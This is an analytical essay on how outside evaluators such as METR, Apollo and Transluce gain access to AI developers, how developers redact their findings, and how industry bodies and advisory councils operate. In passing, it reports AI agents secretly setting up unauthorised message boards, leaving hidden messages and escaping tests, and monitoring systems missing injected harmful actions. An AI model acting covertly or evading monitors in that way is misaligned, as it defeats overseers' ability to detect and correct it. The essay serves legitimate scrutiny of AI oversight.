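The restriction on whom Apollo can talk to may do more harm. In August METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the dates METR was there to study. Remarks like these can show evaluators that they are studying the wrong dates. Apollo can now have such conversations only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

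Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable in that one employee's impression can be mistaken or out of date. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. But because Apollo may need to ask OpenAI for confirmation, an employee who tells Apollo something awkward could expect OpenAI to hear of it.

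The scopes are narrow as well. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October. METR had also said that outsiders running experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Zvi makes the most serious complaint, that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's work at Anthropic does cover safety practices.

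A narrow scope can still be useful, because a small team with one hard question may well find out more than one that browses the company's files. Within its chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, and it may learn how a model comes to misbehave, which its August investigation had to leave out. But calling this arrangement employee-like access is a problem, because customers and lawmakers may conclude that somebody is looking at the whole company.

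OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

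The point about standards is true, but OpenAI had an example to follow, since Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier. Transluce's planned second phase gives some support to the promise of deeper access, as it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. But by early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed its project.

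Critics tend to overlook developers' concern that evaluators could leak confidential information to competitors. METR now has staff inside Anthropic while it assesses OpenAI's largest training run, and each company would very much like to know what the other is doing. OpenAI can reasonably insist that METR use separate teams and that nobody take documents out. Neither measure requires OpenAI to choose which of its employees the team may speak to.

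### Three dismissals

The rules on contact look more worrying because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks earlier. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs around the beginning of October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he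 denies. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI maintains that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the company's full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders write that a thorough investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They deny that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment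 to safety* (2026).

Outsiders can't settle which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but leaves its most serious allegation untestable. Wang's own account leaves room for a breach, since she had access to an inbox she no longer needed for her work. Korbak's account is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. If OpenAI made him its contact for an outside investigation and then fired him partly over that contact, it ought to be able to name the rule he broke.

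The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, urging the company to keep its promise to embed evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to withdraw from its work with METR. OpenAI did not withdraw, and signed METR up again in November. It said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The firings could weaken embedded evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Embedding evaluators is of limited use if employees think that talking to them could get them fired. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a sensible request from the letter, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.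 The rules could list the few subjects that staff must not discuss, such as customers' data, and leave everything else open. They should also bar managers from asking an evaluator who said what.

Balesni later said that during his last week at OpenAI he heard outside assessors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these conversations were happening, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

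### Can six people examine a large company?

Even under Anthropic's terms, the evaluation team is very small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access comes with an employee's volume of documents, and that a team that has to read them and design its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. Large banks, he adds, get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. Other security specialists quoted in the article welcomed the arrangement, and one called it the best news he had seen all week. All of them work for companies that sell security services, so they have some interest in more outside testing.

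Krell is right about the volume. METR's August report drew on about 1,300 transcripts from one week of activity on one message board, and many were several million tokens long. If they averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to finish them, and a team of six would need more than five. Even a team three times that size would need almost two years.

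Any embedded team has to sample, as financial auditors do, and use AI to search the rest. METR's August work shows that sampling can answer some questions well. To check whether OpenAI had supplied a full set of transcripts, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. The team found that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Three people could do this check in a few hours if they had the complete board to sample from.

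Sampling is much worse at finding something rare that nobody expects, and the AI tools do not yet make up for this. METR's analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and frequently failed to highlight the most important findings. Their speed also depended on OpenAI, which raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit but could have refused. An embedded team should have a guaranteed token allowance and be free to use a different developer's model, or an openly available one on the company's own machines, so that it doesn't have to use a model to investigate itself.

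Six evaluators inside a company can probably answer one well-chosen question at a time. Within weeks of moving in, the team at Anthropic had produced METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But a team that size can't also watch everything else that happens, so an embedded evaluator's silence on a subject is no evidence either way unless the evaluator has said that it looked.

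Krell suggests that the test is whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable. The main obstacle, at least for METR, is a shortage of people rather than money. Placing a team of six at each of the six companies whose leaders signed the White House Accord would take 36 people, most of METR's full-time staff, and training more will take years.

Until then, developers could lend staff to do the fetching and sorting under the evaluator's direction. This worked on a small scale in August, when an OpenAI researcher helped METR look for hidden messages in a sample drawn from about 18.8 million other entries in the software store. The evaluator has to choose the sample, though. OpenAI selected the first transcripts itself, using a reasonable search for signs of intrusion, but METR needed a broader set to understand who had been giving the orders.

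## Publishing findings and redacting evidence

An evaluator with access to the relevant records may still be unable to share them. A person familiar with the discussions between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters, according to NDTV, that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. How much the public learns then depends on a clause the two sides agreed to before either knew what the evaluator would find.

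### Four rules on publication

Suppose an evaluator slips 100 harmful actions into an AI agent's work, and the developer's monitoring system misses 40 of them. The evaluator concludes that the monitoring is weak. The table shows what a reader might see under four possible publication rules, starting with the one that gives the developer the most control.

| Rule | What the public may read | What a reader can infer |
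|---|---|---|
| The developer approves the whole text | Nothing, or a report that leaves out monitoring | Only that the developer accepted what is there |
| The developer approves each non-public fact before the evaluator uses it | "The monitoring is weak", perhaps without the figure | The conclusion is the evaluator's own, but the evidence may be a flattering selection |
| The developer can remove any non-public fact, but the evaluator can disclose the removal | "The monitoring is weak. The developer removed our main evidence." | The conclusion is the evaluator's own, and the reader cannot check it |
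| The developer can remove only facts in listed categories | "The system missed 40 of 100", perhaps without details of the actions | Anything missing should belong to a listed category |

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's entire post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has the same right over what evaluators in its lowest tier publish. Evaluators can still publish honest work under this rule, but readers have to take their word that the developer did not interfere.

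The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had approval over only the non-public evidence. That differs from a power to remove any non-public fact, which a developer could use to strip a report down to its conclusions, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public.

Limiting redactions to a short list of categories protects readers best. Anthropic's October terms for METR's embedded staff come closest to this. But a list can also exclude an entire subject. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, for example, rules out publishing anything about models that stay inside the company.

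### Why an evaluator should mark the gaps

If the developer in the example deletes the monitoring result and the evaluator can't mention the deletion, the report looks the same as if the evaluator had never tested the monitoring. A reader may take the missing result as a sign that the monitoring works.

Evaluators can't assume they are free to mention a gap, because even the absence of information can be confidential. METR warns its staff that confirming they lack access to something "reveals information by exclusion". The contract therefore has to explicitly grant the right to mention gaps.

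Once an evaluator has that right, readers can also learn something from the lack of a warning. The Frontier Risk Report states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore take the published evidence to include most of what mattered to METR.

A report can leave out a great deal of evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic had marked no redactions for METR to comment on. Yet the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey, which it only summarised for readers. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. A useful disclosure would cover evidence that a developer never included as well as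 passages it later removed.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

The most important redacted report so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If AI greatly speeds up the making of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, and outsiders who see only released models would notice late. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

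METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though they used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to test the unreleased models itself.

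The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. A year's work would then equal anything from 13 months to almost three years of earlier progress. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to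 benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, where a tester can clearly mark the result. They would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without the extra help from AI.

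### What METR could not show

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The table lists the main redactions.

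| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The 1.9 estimate, its interval and the alternatives | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | The 80% guess, the finding on training compute, staff polls and impressions from interviews | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Will it continue? | METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts |
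| What did METR see? | A summary of the data | The detailed description |

These losses affect some conclusions much more than others. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, compare it with the 1.4 for all developers and decide how far to trust it. They can do almost nothing to check the conclusion about bottlenecks, which matters more for the future because it is METR's reason for thinking that progress could become even faster. METR reports that its own understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

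Anthropic's redactions left in the most striking measure of speed, which was also one of the weakest, and removed several better ones. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since researchers who set up experiments faster still have to wait for the results, and many experiments lead nowhere.

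It is safer to treat the redacted evidence as unknown than as alarming. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Zvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the published one, which may be true.

Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information from METR as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have been useful at the time, because Dario Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

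METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to suspect that evaluators' complaints about redactions are too mild.

### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August account of the subject. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems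 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

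METR's November estimate does not prove the August statement false. Anthropic's factor of two compared its speed with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), while METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's progress with its own past. Anthropic's fault was telling the evaluator about its doubt while giving the public a firmer answer. An early warning threshold is of little use if a developer announces only that it has not reached it, without saying how close it is.

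It is hard to see what secret this protected, because the missing sentence contains no training method, dataset or budget, and rivals could already read in the public version that the speed-up was significant. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and letting it publish the comparison. If METR had needed Anthropic's approval for the whole text, it might have known about the gap and been unable to mention it.

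### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the reports came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that it would be wrong to reveal exactly what is driving the speed-up, because the information is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He wrote that this would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised a report with its own analysis.

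The roadmap argument is a good reason to redact methods. If a particular training technique produced much of the gain, publishing it would help every competitor, including careless ones. The argument also has some force for bottlenecks, since a rival that learns that data is not the limit knows to spend its money elsewhere. It is weaker for estimates of total progress, such as how much Anthropic's algorithms have improved. Such an estimate would show rivals only that fast progress is possible, which the headline of METR's report had already shown them, and not how to achieve it.

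Of McCandlish's two reasons, slowing the spread of dangerous technology benefits everyone, but protecting Anthropic's lead benefits only the company and its investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Most of the deletions could probably be defended on either ground, so readers can't tell which one Anthropic relied on. It could have given a reason for each redaction without revealing the contents.

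However, redaction makes it harder for readers to judge the findings, a problem that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had described six weeks earlier in a personal essay. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Investors can accept an accountant's short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to reach one, but experts on AI acceleration don't agree. METR's own team was divided, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Other researchers therefore need the evidence to find out whether METR weighed it sensibly.

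METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", given the importance of the questions.

Anthropic could reduce the drawbacks of redaction without publishing a roadmap by letting UK AISI or a second evaluator read all 100 pages in confidence and publish whether they agree with METR. It could also set a time limit on the redactions. If Anthropic really is making two years of progress in one, many of its present methods should be of little use to a rival by the end of 2027, and it could release much of the evidence then. Zvi would accept the redactions if there would otherwise be no report, but he wants Congress to subpoena the full text. A subpoena would inform lawmakers sooner, though few of them could interpret the text without expert help, and congressional committees sometimes leak. McCandlish's defence justifies keeping the evidence from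 competitors, but not showing it to only one outside organisation.

### Different terms for the embedded team

METR's report came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedding arrangement, but McCandlish said the study began well before the arrangement and was separate from it. Under the October terms, NDTV reports, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public.

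The first major report under the new terms should therefore contain more evidence. If it has similar gaps, Anthropic will have interpreted "narrow" very loosely, and METR will be free to say so.

### A checklist for reading a redacted report

1. **What could the developer remove?** If the report doesn't state the rule, assume that the developer approved every word.
2. **Could the evaluator say that something was missing?** If it could and reports nothing, that is mildly reassuring. If it could not, its silence tells you nothing.
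3. **Which conclusions still stand on the published evidence?** Judge each one separately. In METR's November report, a reader can weigh the benchmark estimate but has to take the view on bottlenecks on trust.
4. **What did the evaluator never see?** Look for refused requests, excluded interview topics and checks that the developer cancelled. A redaction notice may not cover them.
5. **Does the developer's reason fit what is missing?** A training method could help a rival. A sentence admitting doubt about a safety threshold probably could not.
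6. **Is there a fuller private version of the developer's own report?** If so, find out whether an outsider has compared the two and was free to publish the differences.
7. **Has a second outsider read the full evidence?** Until one has, treat the conclusion as the opinion of a single well-informed witness, however good its reputation.

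## Industry bodies, expert councils and campaign groups

Many of the outside groups that developers work with advise companies, help rival developers coordinate, or campaign for rules that the companies may not want, rather than test models. They produce no test results that an outsider could check, so it matters even more who picks them, who pays them and whether anyone has to act on what they say.

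### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the Forum's revenue as $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, far less than METR raised in 2024.

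Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and its board consists of one employee from each company. Four of the six board members have "policy" or "global affairs" in their job titles. The Forum says in *Our mission* that it does not lobby, although it is in the US tax category for trade associations. When it launched, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that it might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Its director has since testified to Congress. US law doesn't count testimony as lobbying, but testifying does put the industry's view before lawmakers.

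The Forum mostly publishes guidance, including a 2025 brief on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. This guidance mainly describes what members already do or are considering, so it is unlikely to require much that they would find uncomfortable.

The Frontier Model Forum's most useful contribution may be the outside research it funds. The $12 million AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with money from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropies. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. Through one grant, the companies helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which makes their own products look dangerous because recent models far outscore human experts on it.

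A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. As a result, a body governed entirely by company employees awarded the second round. The fund now resembles the common pool that Koivula and Tlaie propose for paying assessors, but it lacks the independent manager meant to protect that pool from its contributors.

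### How members share threats

In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a developer that discovers one can warn the rest before attackers try it on them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. They have also used the arrangement to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update does not give the number of reports or an example of a safeguard that changed. Members have to keep the jailbreaks secret, but they could publish a yearly count without helping anyone attack a model.

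The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. That would fill a gap, since xAI is not a member. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company also announced that they would use the Forum to share information about industrial espionage linked to China, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). This has some bearing on safety, because a stolen model may end up without its safeguards, but it also protects the companies' revenue. The agreement is voluntary, and members have much less reason to disclose that their own agents have escaped from a test.

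### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members now include universities, media organisations and civil society groups. It has published voluntary guidance for companies on releasing large models and on AI-generated media.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 because, it said, it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. This is one group's view and predates today's models, but it is based on experience as a member.

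Neither body has much power over a member that ignores its guidance. The Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work, so it could presumably expel one that abandoned that work. But its board would make the decision, and every other member on the board might fear being expelled next. The annual report describes no penalties.

### A stronger body, on paper

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a more ambitious body by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would operate without government oversight and that its enforcement powers "have not been set out". The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

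The AI companies are modelling their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine brokers or expel them from the industry and is supervised by a government regulator. The companies wanted a federal role too. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. In the same article, someone who had worked with the Forum warns that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation.

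The reported candidates for scientific adviser include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though some people on the list had not been approached. If she accepted, the head of one evaluator would advise the body that decides which competing evaluators are qualified.

### Councils that advise

Anthropic appointed a council on national security and the public sector in August 2025. Its members include two former senators, Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, and two former heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration. Such members can explain which dangers an agency takes seriously. They can also help a company that sells to the government gain access to officials. Outsiders have little way of telling which they do more, because the council's advice is private.

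OpenAI created a council of eight researchers and clinicians in October 2025 to advise on users' wellbeing. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says some of them helped decide which parental controls to build first and shaped the wording of messages to parents whose teenager may be in distress. It also says that OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions.

That same month, Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. When OpenAI briefed the council on it in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The concern about minors was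 well founded, because the age checks at one point classed about 12% of underage users as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

OpenAI kept working on the feature, then shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who had pushed back, while Android Authority mentions only staff and investors. So OpenAI eventually did what the council wanted, but probably for several reasons. The public learned of the council's warning only because someone told a newspaper.

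Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board that gave its advice in public. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced the drones anyway after a school shooting, and had already paused the project when nine board members resigned in protest. The board's advice was not binding, but anyone could see when Axon ignored it, and the resignations damaged Axon's reputation.

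A developer could easily give its council the same power by letting members publish their advice on any product and promising to reply in writing before launch. The table shows how the Forum and OpenAI's council currently do on the five tests.

| Test | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI's wellbeing council |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Member companies supply the whole board | OpenAI chose the members |
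| Payment | Members' fees | The announcement does not mention pay |
| Access | Whatever members volunteer | Briefings and meetings with OpenAI's teams |
| Publication | Publishes guidance; threat reports stay confidential | No promise to publish advice; the January warning came out through the press |
| Consequence | No penalty described | OpenAI decides |

Neither passes. This matters little for the Forum as a place to share jailbreaks, but it would be a serious problem if a company cited membership as evidence that someone was checking its work.

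### Company money for outside groups

Developers also give money to groups that might otherwise criticise them. OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations in July 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which emerged from the company's restructuring that October, has assets of about $130 billion and could give far more. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company and is not legally required to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. A nonprofit that hopes for a grant therefore has to please much the same people who run OpenAI, with no guarantee of getting one.

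In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI regulation. The donation fits Anthropic's stated views, but it makes it harder for voters to tell how much of the campaign for regulation is independent of the industry.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While OpenAI was offering money to nonprofits, it was demanding documents from some of its critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Nathan Calvin's home. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*.

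Calvin kept quiet until the governor had signed the bill. He then wrote, in an account quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about the bill, and he accused the company of intimidation. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. Johnston said his group had never taken money from Elon Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena.

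OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, tied the subpoenas to the company's legal fight with Musk. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics. He also said that using a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only suggested how to harmonise it with other standards.

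OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding, since Musk owns a rival developer and was suing to stop the restructuring. That reason does not easily justify asking for a lawyer's private messages about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, Johnston's trouble with insurers shows that a routine step for a large company can threaten a small group's survival. Other small nonprofits may well decide that criticising OpenAI is not worth the risk.

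### Safety-washing and capture

Critics accuse these partnerships of safety-washing, meaning that a company uses cooperation to gain credibility without changing what it does. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT, made an early version of the argument in The Intercept in 2019, writing that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits. Access Now's resignation supports his argument, and so does OpenAI's work on adult mode after a unanimous warning. The parental controls are modest evidence on the other side, because advisers influenced how OpenAI built a feature it had already decided to build. It's much harder to find a case in which a council or industry body, by itself, stopped a developer from doing something profitable.

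The charge of capture is that critics soften once they depend on a company's money. The best-known example is the think tank New America, which had received millions of dollars from Google and from the family foundation of Google's chairman. In 2017 New America parted with Barry Lynn's team shortly after he praised a European fine against Google. Lynn blamed Google's influence, while New America said he had been uncooperative with colleagues. There is less evidence of capture in AI safety, and SecureBio's virology test counts against the charge, although the test measures a danger that the companies already acknowledge. A better way to check for capture would be to see whether a grant recipient publicly opposed its funder on something like a restructuring.

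David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, uses "regulatory capture" in another sense, arguing that Anthropic's proposed rules would impose costs that large developers can absorb and small ones can't, according to an Axios article reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, similarly warned that companies seeking both new rules and an antitrust exemption could be "moat digging", as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports. This is a fair worry about any standards body that three leading developers design, so smaller developers and civil society groups should have votes on its board. Small models can be dangerous too, though, which makes the worry a weak argument for having no standards.

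Groups that cooperate can reply that outsiders who refuse to do so learn less. Nobody outside OpenAI could have warned it about adult mode in January without knowing the project's status, and a campaigner who turns down every briefing has to rely on leaks and company publications. The reply is strongest when the group can speak freely about what it learns, because a council member bound to silence may know more than a campaigner but can do less with that knowledge.

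Some groups prefer to go to court. In November 2026 Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, asking a judge in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying certain advanced models. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* quotes the Alliance's chief executive, who cites public warnings of catastrophe by the companies' own executives. The court seems unlikely to grant such a sweeping order, but if the case survives the companies' first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents that no advisory council has seen.

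## Whether outside findings have changed developers' decisions

An outside finding can lead a developer to fix a bug, correct a document, delay a release or abandon a plan. An engineer can often fix a bug in a day, while abandoning a model wastes months of work and may send customers to a rival. A long list of fixed bugs is therefore weak evidence that outsiders constrain a developer, whereas one abandoned plan would be strong evidence if the outsiders caused it.

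Developers fixed flaws that CAISI and UK AISI reported in 2025. Five other cases help show whether outsiders can influence decisions that demand more of developers.

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its tests of gpt-oss, its openly available model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI considered only advice relevant to catastrophic risk that it could act on within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

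OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17, which means it declined eight. METR counts eight of the 17 as implemented and one as partly addressed.

| Subject of the advice | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 | None made |
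| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 (partly addressed) |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

Some of the changes were substantial. METR wanted more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. It also wrote new questions based on procedures that are not available online. The correction presumably made gpt-oss look safer, so good outside advice does not always make a developer more cautious.

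OpenAI only partly addressed the urgent recommendation that would have constrained it most. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High", the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI first answered that it uses a holistic process, then that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

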